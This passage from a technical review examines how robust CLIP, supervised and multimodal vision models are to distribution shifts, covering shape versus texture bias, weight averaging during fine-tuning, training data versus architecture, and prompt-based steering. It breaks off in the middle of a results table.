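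Vishniakov and colleagues found something similar with error ratios. Their two CLIP models had much lower ratios than their two supervised models for shape, subcategory, texture, partly hidden objects and dark pictures. But the CLIP models were about 18 points less accurate overall, so a lower ratio could still mean more errors. The CLIP transformer got 33% of all the photographs wrong and the supervised one 14.5%, so the CLIP transformer would make fewer mistakes on a factor only if its ratio were less than half the supervised one's.

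### Could naming mistakes produce the same result?

CLIP models do better than ImageNet models on several factors that ImageNet models do poorly on, such as shape and texture, and worse on two that ImageNet models do well on, pose and partial view. One possible reason is better vision. Another is that zero-shot models make extra mistakes on all kinds of photographs because they have to work from class names. They may confuse "maillot" with "swimsuit" even in an ordinary picture.

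A made-up example shows how this could happen. A classifier starts with 84% overall accuracy and error ratios of about 2.1 for texture and 0.8 for pose. Misleading names then turn a random one in five of its right answers into wrong ones.

| | Overall accuracy | Texture | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 84% | 66% | 87% |
| Same classifier with naming mistakes | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Weaker classifier with the original error ratios | 67% | 30% | 74% |

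The classifier with naming mistakes seems much more robust to changes in texture than the weaker classifier and slightly less robust to changes in pose, even though its visual ability is the same as it was at the start. Fine-tuning on ImageNet would teach a model the dataset's naming conventions, which should shrink both differences. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned CLIP models did better than zero-shot ones on partial view and worse on texture.

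Naming mistakes cannot explain all of CLIP's advantage, because CLIP models are ahead on colour even though ImageNet models also find unusual colours fairly easy. Tu and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they use only accuracy on ImageNet's own photographs as a reference. Shi and colleagues found that much of CLIP's apparent robustness on other test sets disappeared once they added a second reference set. Nobody seems to have repeated that check for individual factors such as shape and pattern.

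### Unusual patterns

Tu and colleagues list six factors on which zero-shot CLIP models lead and two on which they trail, and pattern is in neither group. With 6,571 photographs, even a two-point lead should have been visible, so it is unlikely that a large advantage was missed for lack of data.

Fine-tuned CLIP models did better on pattern than zero-shot ones, apparently even after allowing for their higher overall accuracy. They also did better on pattern, shape and subcategory than other models pretrained on large datasets. However, 18 of the 32 fine-tuned models in the original pool were also trained on ImageNet-12K, a larger set of labelled photographs, before the usual 1,000 classes, so some of the improvement may come from those extra labels.

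Changing the wording given to the text network did not change robustness on pattern. By default, the researchers described each class in 80 ways, such as "a photo of a cat", and combined the results. With only one description, five CLIP models trained on WIT became less accurate overall, but their accuracy on pattern fell by about as much as the fitted line predicts. Descriptions written by language models raised overall accuracy, and the models again stayed on the line.

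These results, like the low error ratio for pattern, provide little evidence about how models handle markings that suggest a different animal, such as a leopard's rosettes on a cat.

### Why every model does worse on unusual shapes

The diagonal line on each plot marks where a model would be as accurate on photographs with the factor as it is overall. For shape, texture and smaller objects, all the models, including the CLIP models, lie below the line, so their error ratios are above 1. For example, one CLIP transformer trained on LAION-400M gets 67% of all the photographs right but only 56% of those with an unusual shape, so its error ratio is 44/33, or about 1.3.

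Tu and colleagues attribute this to the training images. Web collections probably contain few objects with unusual shapes, surfaces or sizes, so a model can do well in training by relying on the usual outline, texture and size. They argue that unusual backgrounds and partial views are common, so models learn to rely less on the surroundings. The argument about backgrounds is hard to reconcile with the COVAR results, in which a CLIP model scored 24 points lower with new backgrounds, though COVAR's backgrounds are probably stranger than most in ImageNet.

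Checking the explanation would require counting the unusual shapes in the training data. Tu and colleagues suggest an easy method, which averages a ResNet-50's features over the ImageNet-X photographs for each factor and then assigns each training image to the factor whose average it most resembles. They do not report such counts for LAION, and outsiders cannot produce them for WIT. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since they are more common among photographs with unusual shapes and textures.

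### LAION and WIT

CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on WIT, but less robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. Results for larger objects were mixed. Increasing the LAION training set from 80 million to 400 million and 2 billion images did not change how robust the models were relative to their overall accuracy.

The comparison is less broad than the number of models suggests. Only 12 of the original 51 zero-shot models listed in the supplement were trained on WIT, and five pairs of LAION models appear to be copies saved one pass apart in the same training run. The convolutional models also differ in architecture as well as training data, since all those trained on WIT are ResNets and all those trained on LAION are ConvNeXts. The added CommonPool models don't provide a very different data source, because CommonPool and LAION both draw on Common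 Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Filtering the training images can raise accuracy on unusual shapes. A CLIP transformer trained on 400 million unfiltered LAION images got 56% of the shape photographs right, and one with the same architecture trained on 400 million filtered images (MetaCLIP) got 61%. But average accuracy on seven ordinary and shifted test sets rose by about as much, from 61% to 67%, so filtering does not seem to have helped with shape in particular.

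### Shape bias before and after fine-tuning

Tu and colleagues also ran the cue-conflict test. Zero-shot CLIP models, even those with convolutional image networks, had a stronger shape bias than standard models, models trained on more data and fine-tuned CLIP models. But ViT-B/16, a common CLIP transformer, still gave the texture answer slightly more often than the shape answer. Its shape bias was 0.47, compared with about 0.96 for people.

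Model size doesn't explain the difference. Of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million images, the larger (ViT-L/14) had a shape bias of 0.54 and the smaller (ViT-B/32) had 0.63. Tu and colleagues therefore speculate that CLIP's training objective, matching images to texts, causes the difference. To test this, they fine-tuned two CLIP models on ImageNet in several ways.

| Version | Shape bias, ViT-B/32 | Shape bias, ViT-B/16 |
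|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the network to pick the right class from a fixed list. Contrastive fine-tuning uses the same photographs but keeps CLIP's original task, so the network learns to match each photograph to a text containing its class name. The photographs therefore cannot be the main reason ordinary fine-tuning weakens shape bias.

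This is reasonable evidence that the training objective matters, though the other two methods add little to it. CoOp adjusts only the description given to the text network, and Tip-Adapter adds a small component that compares a new image with stored examples. Neither method alters the image network, so its shape bias was unlikely to change.

Other experiments give the idea partial support. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested one CLIP transformer at different stages of its training and found a strong texture bias early on that declined as training continued. The objective was the same throughout, so matching images to texts does not produce a preference for shape straight away. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added language to ordinary supervised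 training on small datasets. In one method, an extra penalty pushes the network to represent two images similarly when a language model represents their class descriptions similarly. This shifted the network's decisions towards shape without captions for individual images.

Shape bias also depends on the resolution of the images used in fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of fine-tuned models, with images 224 pixels wide in one version and 336 or 384 in the other. The higher-resolution version had lower shape bias in every pair, by 6 to 12 points. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION, shape bias was 0.45 at 224 pixels and 0.33 at 384. The higher-resolution versions were as accurate or slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs but less accurate on the repainted photographs in Stylized-ImageNet. Larger images may make fine surface detail more useful, but the experiment does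 not test this.

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on shifted images. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning raised a CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered its average over five shifted test sets from 48.7% to 44.2%. Accuracy fell by 12 points on ImageNet-R but rose by nine on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. These scores don't show whether the model lost accuracy on ImageNet-R's renditions because it relied less on shape or because its last stage of training used only photographs.

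### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to avoid most of this loss. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a CLIP model in the ordinary way and then averages each of its weights (the numbers a network learns) with the value it had before:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned model's, and α sets the mixture. With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.40 to 0.60 during fine-tuning ends up at 0.50. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than either original. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP transformer.

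| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both original models on all six test sets. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a model that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and stays close to it, so the networks between the two are also accurate.

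The case where fine-tuning changes only the last layer is easier to analyse. If g is the image's feature vector and W₀ and W₁ are the last layer's weights before and after, then

g · ((1 − α)W₀ + αW₁) = (1 − α)(g · W₀) + α(g · W₁)

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The zero-shot model tended to have a wider gap between its top two scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones. When the two disagree, the average therefore tends to side with the model that is better suited to the image.

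WiSE-FT also makes the result less sensitive to the training settings. In one comparison, two learning rates (how much the weights change at each step) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. This makes the shape-bias comparison above less certain, since a different learning rate might have changed how much shape bias each method preserved.

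The effect of weight averaging (WiSE-FT) on robustness to individual visual factors is less clear. When Tu and colleagues applied it to CLIP models trained on WIT, robustness to larger objects fell slightly. That factor has only 157 photographs, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network, maintained robustness on several factors. Contrastive fine-tuning, which kept the shape bias, improved robustness to pattern but reduced it for larger objects. The shape-bias comparison did not include WiSE-FT, so it did not test whether weight averaging also preserves the preference for shape.

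### Noise, blur and repainted photographs

ImageNet-X contains only unaltered photographs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* also covers altered ones and reaches a much less favourable conclusion about CLIP. It compares OpenAI's CLIP models with standard classifiers of matching architecture. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Architecture | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Stylized-ImageNet |
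|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| | CLIP | 59.9 | 26.7 | 12.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | Standard | 78.7 | 50.8 | 30.6 |
| | CLIP | 63.4 | 40.3 | 17.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 84.2 | 60.1 | 36.4 |
| | CLIP | 68.4 | 43.9 | 25.8 |

The CLIP models did worse on corrupted and repainted photographs in every pair. The benchmark paper suggests that CLIP's training data may have contained few such images. But the CLIP models were also about 15 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, and the paper describes effective robustness, which adjusts for that difference, as comparable. A larger CLIP ResNet in the same study (ResNet50x16) had 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet, lower than the standard ResNet-50, yet scored slightly higher on both corrupted photographs (41.4%) and repainted ones (20.5%). The results show that CLIP models lack the general advantage on these changes that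 they have on sketches and renditions, but not that CLIP training makes a model unusually fragile to them.

The Stylized-ImageNet scores also show that a preference for shape can help very little. Repainted photographs keep most of their outlines, so a model that relies on shape should do well on them. Apart from its Tip-Adapter version, the zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 had the highest shape bias in the fine-tuning comparison above, but it recognised only 17% of the repainted photographs.

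## Does architecture or training data matter more?

CLIP models differ from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in their training images, use of captions, training objective and often architecture, so any of these could explain why a CLIP model handles a shift better. Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that training data matters more than architecture for natural shifts. Architecture seems to matter more for noise, blur and other corruptions, though studies disagree about which architecture does best.

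### Published models and retrained models

Researchers can compare published models or train their own. Testing published models takes little compute, so a study can include hundreds of them, as Taori and colleagues did. But developers who adopt a new architecture often also use more images, stronger augmentation, larger networks and longer training, which makes the effect of architecture hard to isolate. In this invented example with eight models, architecture makes no difference to accuracy on shifted images.

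| | 1 million training images | 400 million training images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 40% (three models) | 60% (one model) | 45% |
| Transformers | 40% (one model) | 60% (three models) | 55% |

The transformers lead by 10 points on average only because more of them had the larger training set. Testing 800 models in the same proportions would give the same misleading gap with a smaller margin of error. Comparing models trained on the same amount of data removes the gap, but this requires published models of both architectures at both training set sizes.

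Training different models under the same conditions separates the effect of architecture from that of training data. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of shift over time, trains four families of network at three sizes on the same yearbook portraits. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) trains three types of driving network on equal amounts of data with the same schedule. But training is expensive, so these studies usually cover few models and small datasets, and their results may not hold at larger scale.

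### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

The view that data matters most comes largely from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). They considered five possible causes of CLIP's high effective robustness: the number of training images, the source of those images, the training captions, the wording given to the text network at test time, and the contrastive objective, which pulls matching image-caption pairs together. They left out architecture because Radford and colleagues had already found that it did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models.

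Earlier work ruled out the number of training images as the explanation for differences in robustness, because models trained on a random subset of a training set stay on the same line relating standard test accuracy to accuracy on shifted images.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a set of 463,622 ImageNet photographs with both text and class labels. They traced the photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. The set covers about 36% of the ImageNet training set, and the text contains the class name for 94% of its images. They then trained a ResNet-50 image network on these photographs in two ways, once with the text, as part of a CLIP model, and once with the class labels.

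On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Without that network, the best model trained on the original texts reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so comparing it with OpenAI's models is valid only if the line holds over a wide range of accuracy.

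In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces robust models. They took a vision transformer trained with SimCLR on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The resulting model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, although the fine-tuned one had never learned to process sentences.

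The tests did not support the other two causes either. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, effective robustness rose no more than it did when random guesses replaced some of the model's answers. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet, including SimSiam and SwAV, showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from a more diverse set of training images, and that captions help indirectly by allowing models to train on unlabelled images. The experiments don't fully support the first conclusion. Replacing ImageNet with YFCC changes robustness, but the two collections differ in many ways besides diversity.

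### Mixing training sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found that combining two training collections usually doesn't work better than using either one alone, which suggests that diversity isn't all that matters. They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on six sources, using at most 15 million image-text pairs in most experiments. The sources included YFCC, LAION, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Reddit posts (RedCaps), and a Wikipedia collection called WIT, which is different from OpenAI's private set of the same name.

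No source of training data was best for every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, where the shift is mild, models from all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the lines for the separate sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. Averaging the raw scores of a YFCC model and a LAION model had the same effect as mixing the data, so developers can estimate how a mixture would perform before training on it. A mixture may still be sensible when the developer doesn't know which shift to expect, but for any particular shift it is less robust than the best single source.

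### Newer tests of the data explanation

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) directly varied the diversity of the training data. They trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size with different mixtures of styles, then tested the models on sketches of classes that they had held back. The other styles in the table are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

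| Training images | Accuracy on held-back sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other classes in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of all the classes in the test | 44.3% |

Training on other styles greatly helped the model with sketches it had never seen, though not as much as training on sketches of the right classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the surprising dip in the third row occurs because the model learns a false rule, that every sketch shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. The fourth row supports this explanation. Diverse training data didn't help with every style, since the models still failed on doodles when training left them out.

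The overall pattern was the same with a ResNet-50 and two kinds of transformer, which supports training data as the explanation. But CLIP models were consistently more robust than supervised classifiers trained on similar data mixtures, a difference that Fang and colleagues had not found. Captions may help because they can name the style as well as the object ("a sketch of a dog"), while class labels name only the object.

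Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, found no such advantage on milder shifts. They trained CLIP, which learns from captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images with the same vision transformer, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, compared with 66.4% and 53.5% for DINO. Captions did help with fine distinctions, such as naming car models, where CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. The study did not test sketches or renditions, where captions might matter more.

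Comparisons of published models suggest that training data matters more than architecture. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared models built on five image networks, both convolutional and transformer. CLIP models trained on large web collections were robust with all five networks. Supervised models trained on ImageNet were not robust with any of the four networks tested; the team could not get supervised training to work for the fifth and largest. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, available only for the ResNet-50, were not robust either. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) kept the ResNet-50 architecture and added pretraining, which raised the model's score on real-world datasets from 52.6% to 67.8%. Some of that gain probably reflects better accuracy in general.

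The studies that measure effective robustness mostly use ImageNet as the only reference set. CLIP's advantage largely disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second reference set, as Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens the idea that diverse data makes a model robust to shifts in general.

### Architecture and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues found that newer architectures mostly stayed on the line for natural shifts. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, tested a more deliberate change, a ConvNeXt with rotation built in. An ordinary convolutional network has to learn separately what a wing looks like when it points left and when it points up. The modified network, ConvNeXt-C4, applies each filter in four orientations and keeps a separate set of features for each. Turning the image by 90 degrees just moves the features from one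 set to the next. To preserve this property, the layers that combine orientations use

y_r = Σ_s W_((s − r) mod 4) · x_s

where x_s holds the incoming features for orientation s and y_r the outgoing features for orientation r. The weights W depend only on the angle between the two orientations.

Hölzl and colleagues compared an ordinary ConvNeXt with ConvNeXt-C4, a version with built-in rotation. When both were trained from scratch on nine datasets, ConvNeXt-C4 was more accurate by an average of 10.3 points, with a sixth as many parameters. Its lead shrank as the number of training images N grew, roughly following 52.7 − 9.7 · log₁₀(N), which reaches zero at about 267,000 images. When both were first trained on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 2.8 points, so the additional data made up for its lack of built-in rotation.

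The team also used natural shifts to test the networks trained from scratch. The table shows ConvNeXt-C4's lead in percentage points, with the middle column calculated from the published validation scores.

| Training set and shifted test set | Lead on ordinary images | Lead on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, then dogs from another collection | 15.22 | 15.26 |
| Tumour tissue, then slides from other hospitals | 1.84 | 2.25 |
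| Scenes, then scenes from another collection | 2.74 | 1.49 |

The leads on shifted images are about what we would expect from the leads on ordinary images, so there is little sign of effective robustness. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points on ImageNetV2.

### Architecture and corruptions

Architecture has clearer effects when images are altered. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's CLIP transformers with its CLIP ResNets of similar size, all trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. They applied nine alterations, including JPEG compression, fog, blur and noise, each at several strengths. They measured the spread of the altered copies' feature vectors as the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. A radius of 0 means the alteration did not change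 the feature vectors.

The transformers had a smaller radius for every alteration on all three datasets. Training also mattered, but its effect varied with the alteration. With the same transformer architecture, DINOv2 was steadier than CLIP under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but less steady under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

A smaller radius doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. If a network places all its classes close together, a small shift in the features can change its answer. The team measured accuracy only for two transformers, and within each, accuracy fell as the radius grew. The study therefore shows that CLIP's transformers have steadier features than its ResNets, but not that they classify more of the altered images correctly.

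By contrast, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that a convolutional network came first on each of six small datasets. It compared 40 pretrained networks after fine-tuning them on those datasets with two kinds of adversarial training. The best overall was a ConvNeXt pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet.

That ranking is weak evidence about natural shifts, because the study tested none. The score combines accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under three families of adversarial attack, and average accuracy under 11 common corruptions. Adversarial attacks make up three-fifths of the score and common corruptions one-fifth. The study also matched the networks' fine-tuning but not their pretraining data. Its results and those for CLIP can both be right, because they concern different training and different measures.

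### Changing what the model learns to predict

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the image x. It can rely on any feature that separates the classes, such as the background. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given each class, which requires it to model the whole image. It then applies Bayes' rule and chooses the class with the largest p(x|y) · p(y).

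Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, did this with diffusion models. To classify an image, the program adds random noise ε to it. The model then tries to predict that noise once for each class, as if the image belonged to that class. After repeating this with different noise, the program picks the class with the smallest average error:

ŷ = argmin_y E‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

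Here x_t is the noisy image and ε_θ is the model's prediction. The team trained all the models from scratch. For the tumour images, shifted accuracy in the table means accuracy on images from a new hospital. For the others, it means accuracy on the worst-performing group. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Ordinary classifier, standard | Ordinary classifier, shifted | Generative, standard | Generative, shifted |
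|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |

On birds and satellite images, the generative classifiers showed the same relationship between standard and shifted accuracy as the others, so their better shifted accuracy went with better standard accuracy. On faces, and possibly on tumours, they showed effective robustness, meaning that their shifted accuracy was higher than their standard accuracy would predict. But on faces, training an ordinary classifier on equal numbers of images from each class raised its shifted accuracy to 68.9%, almost as high as the generative classifier's.

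The image experiments also changed the architecture, from a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters to a diffusion network with 395 million. Larger ResNets did no better, so size is unlikely to explain the difference in results, but the networks differ in other ways. A test on online comments used the same network throughout and changed only the training objective. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues say the diffusion classifiers currently need too much computation to be practical, since the model has to process every image many times for every class.

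### Judging a comparison

Five checks help in deciding how much a comparison of models shows:

- Did the models train on the same images, including any pretraining? If not, a difference between architectures may really be a difference in data.
- Do the models have the same standard accuracy, or did the researchers adjust for it? The rotation study shows how a 15-point lead under shift can merely repeat a 15-point lead on ordinary images.
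- Did the models learn the same classes? The labels that Fang and colleagues extracted from YFCC cover only 953 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If CLIP did as well on the other 47 as on the rest, they would account for about 1.8 points of its 2.2-point lead on ImageNet.
- Did the researchers train each model several times? Hölzl and colleagues also built rotation into a transformer, which beat a comparable one by 2.6 points on aircraft photographs. With three runs of each and widely varying results, the standard error of that lead is about 3.1 points.
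- How large is the uncertainty from the test images? ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs, so a score near 53% has a standard error of about half a point. The half-point gap between CLIP and DINO on that set is therefore too small to show that either is better.

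## Do large multimodal models still fail on these changes?

Most of the models compared so far can only choose a class from a list. A large multimodal model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, takes in pictures and text and answers in sentences, so it can also describe an object or count its legs. LLaVA, an open model, has a typical design. An image encoder from CLIP, or from the similar SigLIP, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and the question together. Training LLaVA changes the projector and the language model but not the encoder, so any weakness in CLIP's features could carry over.

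### How the question affects the score

To score a multimodal model as a classifier, researchers have to turn its sentences into class names. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes. In one, the models answered freely, and the researchers matched each answer to the class name with the most similar text vector. In another, the models chose from a list of all 1,000 class names. They sometimes gave a name that was not on the list, which the researchers either counted as wrong or replaced with the nearest listed name. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using ImageNet's original labels.

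| Model | Free answer | List of 1,000, other names wrong | List of 1,000, other names matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy varies by almost 19 points depending on the method, and no method is best for every model. Many studies offer only four choices, which makes the task easier. Accuracy was 10% to 15% lower when the wrong choices were classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they were random.

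Label errors also affect how GPT-4o compares with specialist models. With corrected labels, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while that of EVA-02, a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at 90%, so the gap shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. On single-label photographs where ImageNet's label was wrong, GPT-4o was right more often than EVA-02 (38% against 27%), probably because EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and its contemporaries were not close to the best specialist models on any standard vision task, but on ImageNet, at least, part of such a gap can come from the labels and the scoring.

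### LLaVA and CLIP on the same pictures

Tu and colleagues tested what a language model adds by comparing CLIP and SigLIP with six LLaVA models built on their encoders. They used ImageNet-D, the generated pictures that several classifiers had misclassified. Each question offered the correct class and the three wrong classes that a separate "selecting" model had scored highest for that picture. The table gives percentage accuracy on objects with unusual textures. Mistral, Llama 2 and Vicuna are language models.

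| Model | Wrong options from ResNet-50 | Wrong options from SigLIP | Wrong options from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 95 | 21 | 13 |
| CLIP encoder with Mistral | 80 | 28 | 25 |
| CLIP encoder with Llama 2 | 86 | 34 | 30 |
| CLIP encoder with Vicuna | 91 | 42 | 42 |
| SigLIP alone | 99 | 61 | 65 |
| SigLIP encoder with Vicuna | 94 | 43 | 44 |

In the last column, CLIP's encoder with Vicuna added is about three times as accurate as CLIP, but the test's design puts CLIP at a disadvantage. CLIP's 13% is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, largely because the options always include the wrong class that CLIP rates most likely. Having only four choices therefore makes the task easier for other models but not for CLIP. SigLIP got 65% right on the same questions without a language model.

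When the wrong options came from ResNet-50, LLaVA did slightly worse than CLIP. Adding any of the three language models to SigLIP's encoder lowered accuracy on every set of options. (The paper's text describes large gains for SigLIP too, but its table shows none.) The results therefore don't show that a language model generally makes an image encoder more robust to new textures.

The choice of language model affects accuracy. With the same CLIP encoder and questions, accuracy was 25% with Mistral and 42% with Vicuna. Tu and colleagues suggest that the language model helps when CLIP's match between picture and class name is weak. It may also help that LLaVA's language model receives many vectors per picture, whereas CLIP compares a single vector with each class name.

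### Can a prompt change shape bias?

A multimodal model's language component could also affect whether the model classifies images by shape or texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested multimodal models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images, asking "Which option best describes the image?" and listing 16 lettered classes. The 19 models that followed the instructions had a shape bias between 48% and 74%. A large CLIP model scored about 60%, an ordinary ResNet-50 22% and people 96%. Asking for a short description instead of a letter made little difference on average.

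The models' shape bias differed from that of their encoders alone by between −9.5 and +7.4 points, so the models did not simply repeat what their encoders would have answered. In the three models whose probabilities the researchers examined, nearly all the probability went to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape class and the texture class for only 18% of images. The encoder's features contained information about both cues, but the language model's answer usually reflected only one.

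The researchers then asked the models to "identify the primary shape" or "identify the primary texture". Asking about texture usually changed the answers more than asking about shape, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting shape bias and accuracy as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question, and different prompts gave values from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the final test, so the effect on new images might be smaller. People are also hard to redirect. When Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only to about 70%. These percentages are all approximate because, as Kim and colleagues showed, the texture cue can contain some shape.

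*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used seven other conflicts to test newer models that anyone can download, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. The conflict most similar to shape against texture combines the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, but no model did so more than 61% of the time.

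How well prompts steered the models depended on which cues conflicted. When two photographs were side by side, asking about the left half made the models name the object on the left nearly every time. But when prompts were written to favour coarse structure, the share of answers that matched it rose to only 56% to 68% in the four models tested.

To find out why, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features to identify both objects in each picture. The classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate when the objects were side by side, but at most 72% accurate when one object formed the coarse structure and the other the fine detail. The language model may therefore receive features in which the two cues are hard to separate, whatever the prompt. In two models, they added 32 learned vectors to the image encoder's input and left the rest of the model unchanged. One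 set of vectors raised the share of answers matching the coarse structure to 99%, and another raised the share matching the fine detail to between 87% and 99%. This method is more effective than a prompt but requires separate training for each cue.

CLIP, an older model, can mistake an object for something else if the other thing's name is written on it, but the larger multimodal models now rarely do. When Gavrikov and colleagues wrote the name of one object across a photograph of another, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object only 29% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter version chose it 97% of the time. InternVL3.5 also improved with size, from 40% to 95%.

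### Familiar answers about altered objects

A multimodal model can recognise an altered object and still describe it wrongly. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to change one property, such as the shape of a traffic sign, the colour of an animal or its number of legs, and asked models about that property. One picture shows a diamond-shaped stop sign. The researchers kept a picture only if two people who did not know the intended answer agreed on it. The main test has 510 altered pictures and 650 ordinary ones.

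Models often gave the answer that would be right for a normal object. The researchers then added 16 worked examples to the prompt, each with another picture, a question and the correct answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy on altered and ordinary pictures combined.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 | 79.6 |
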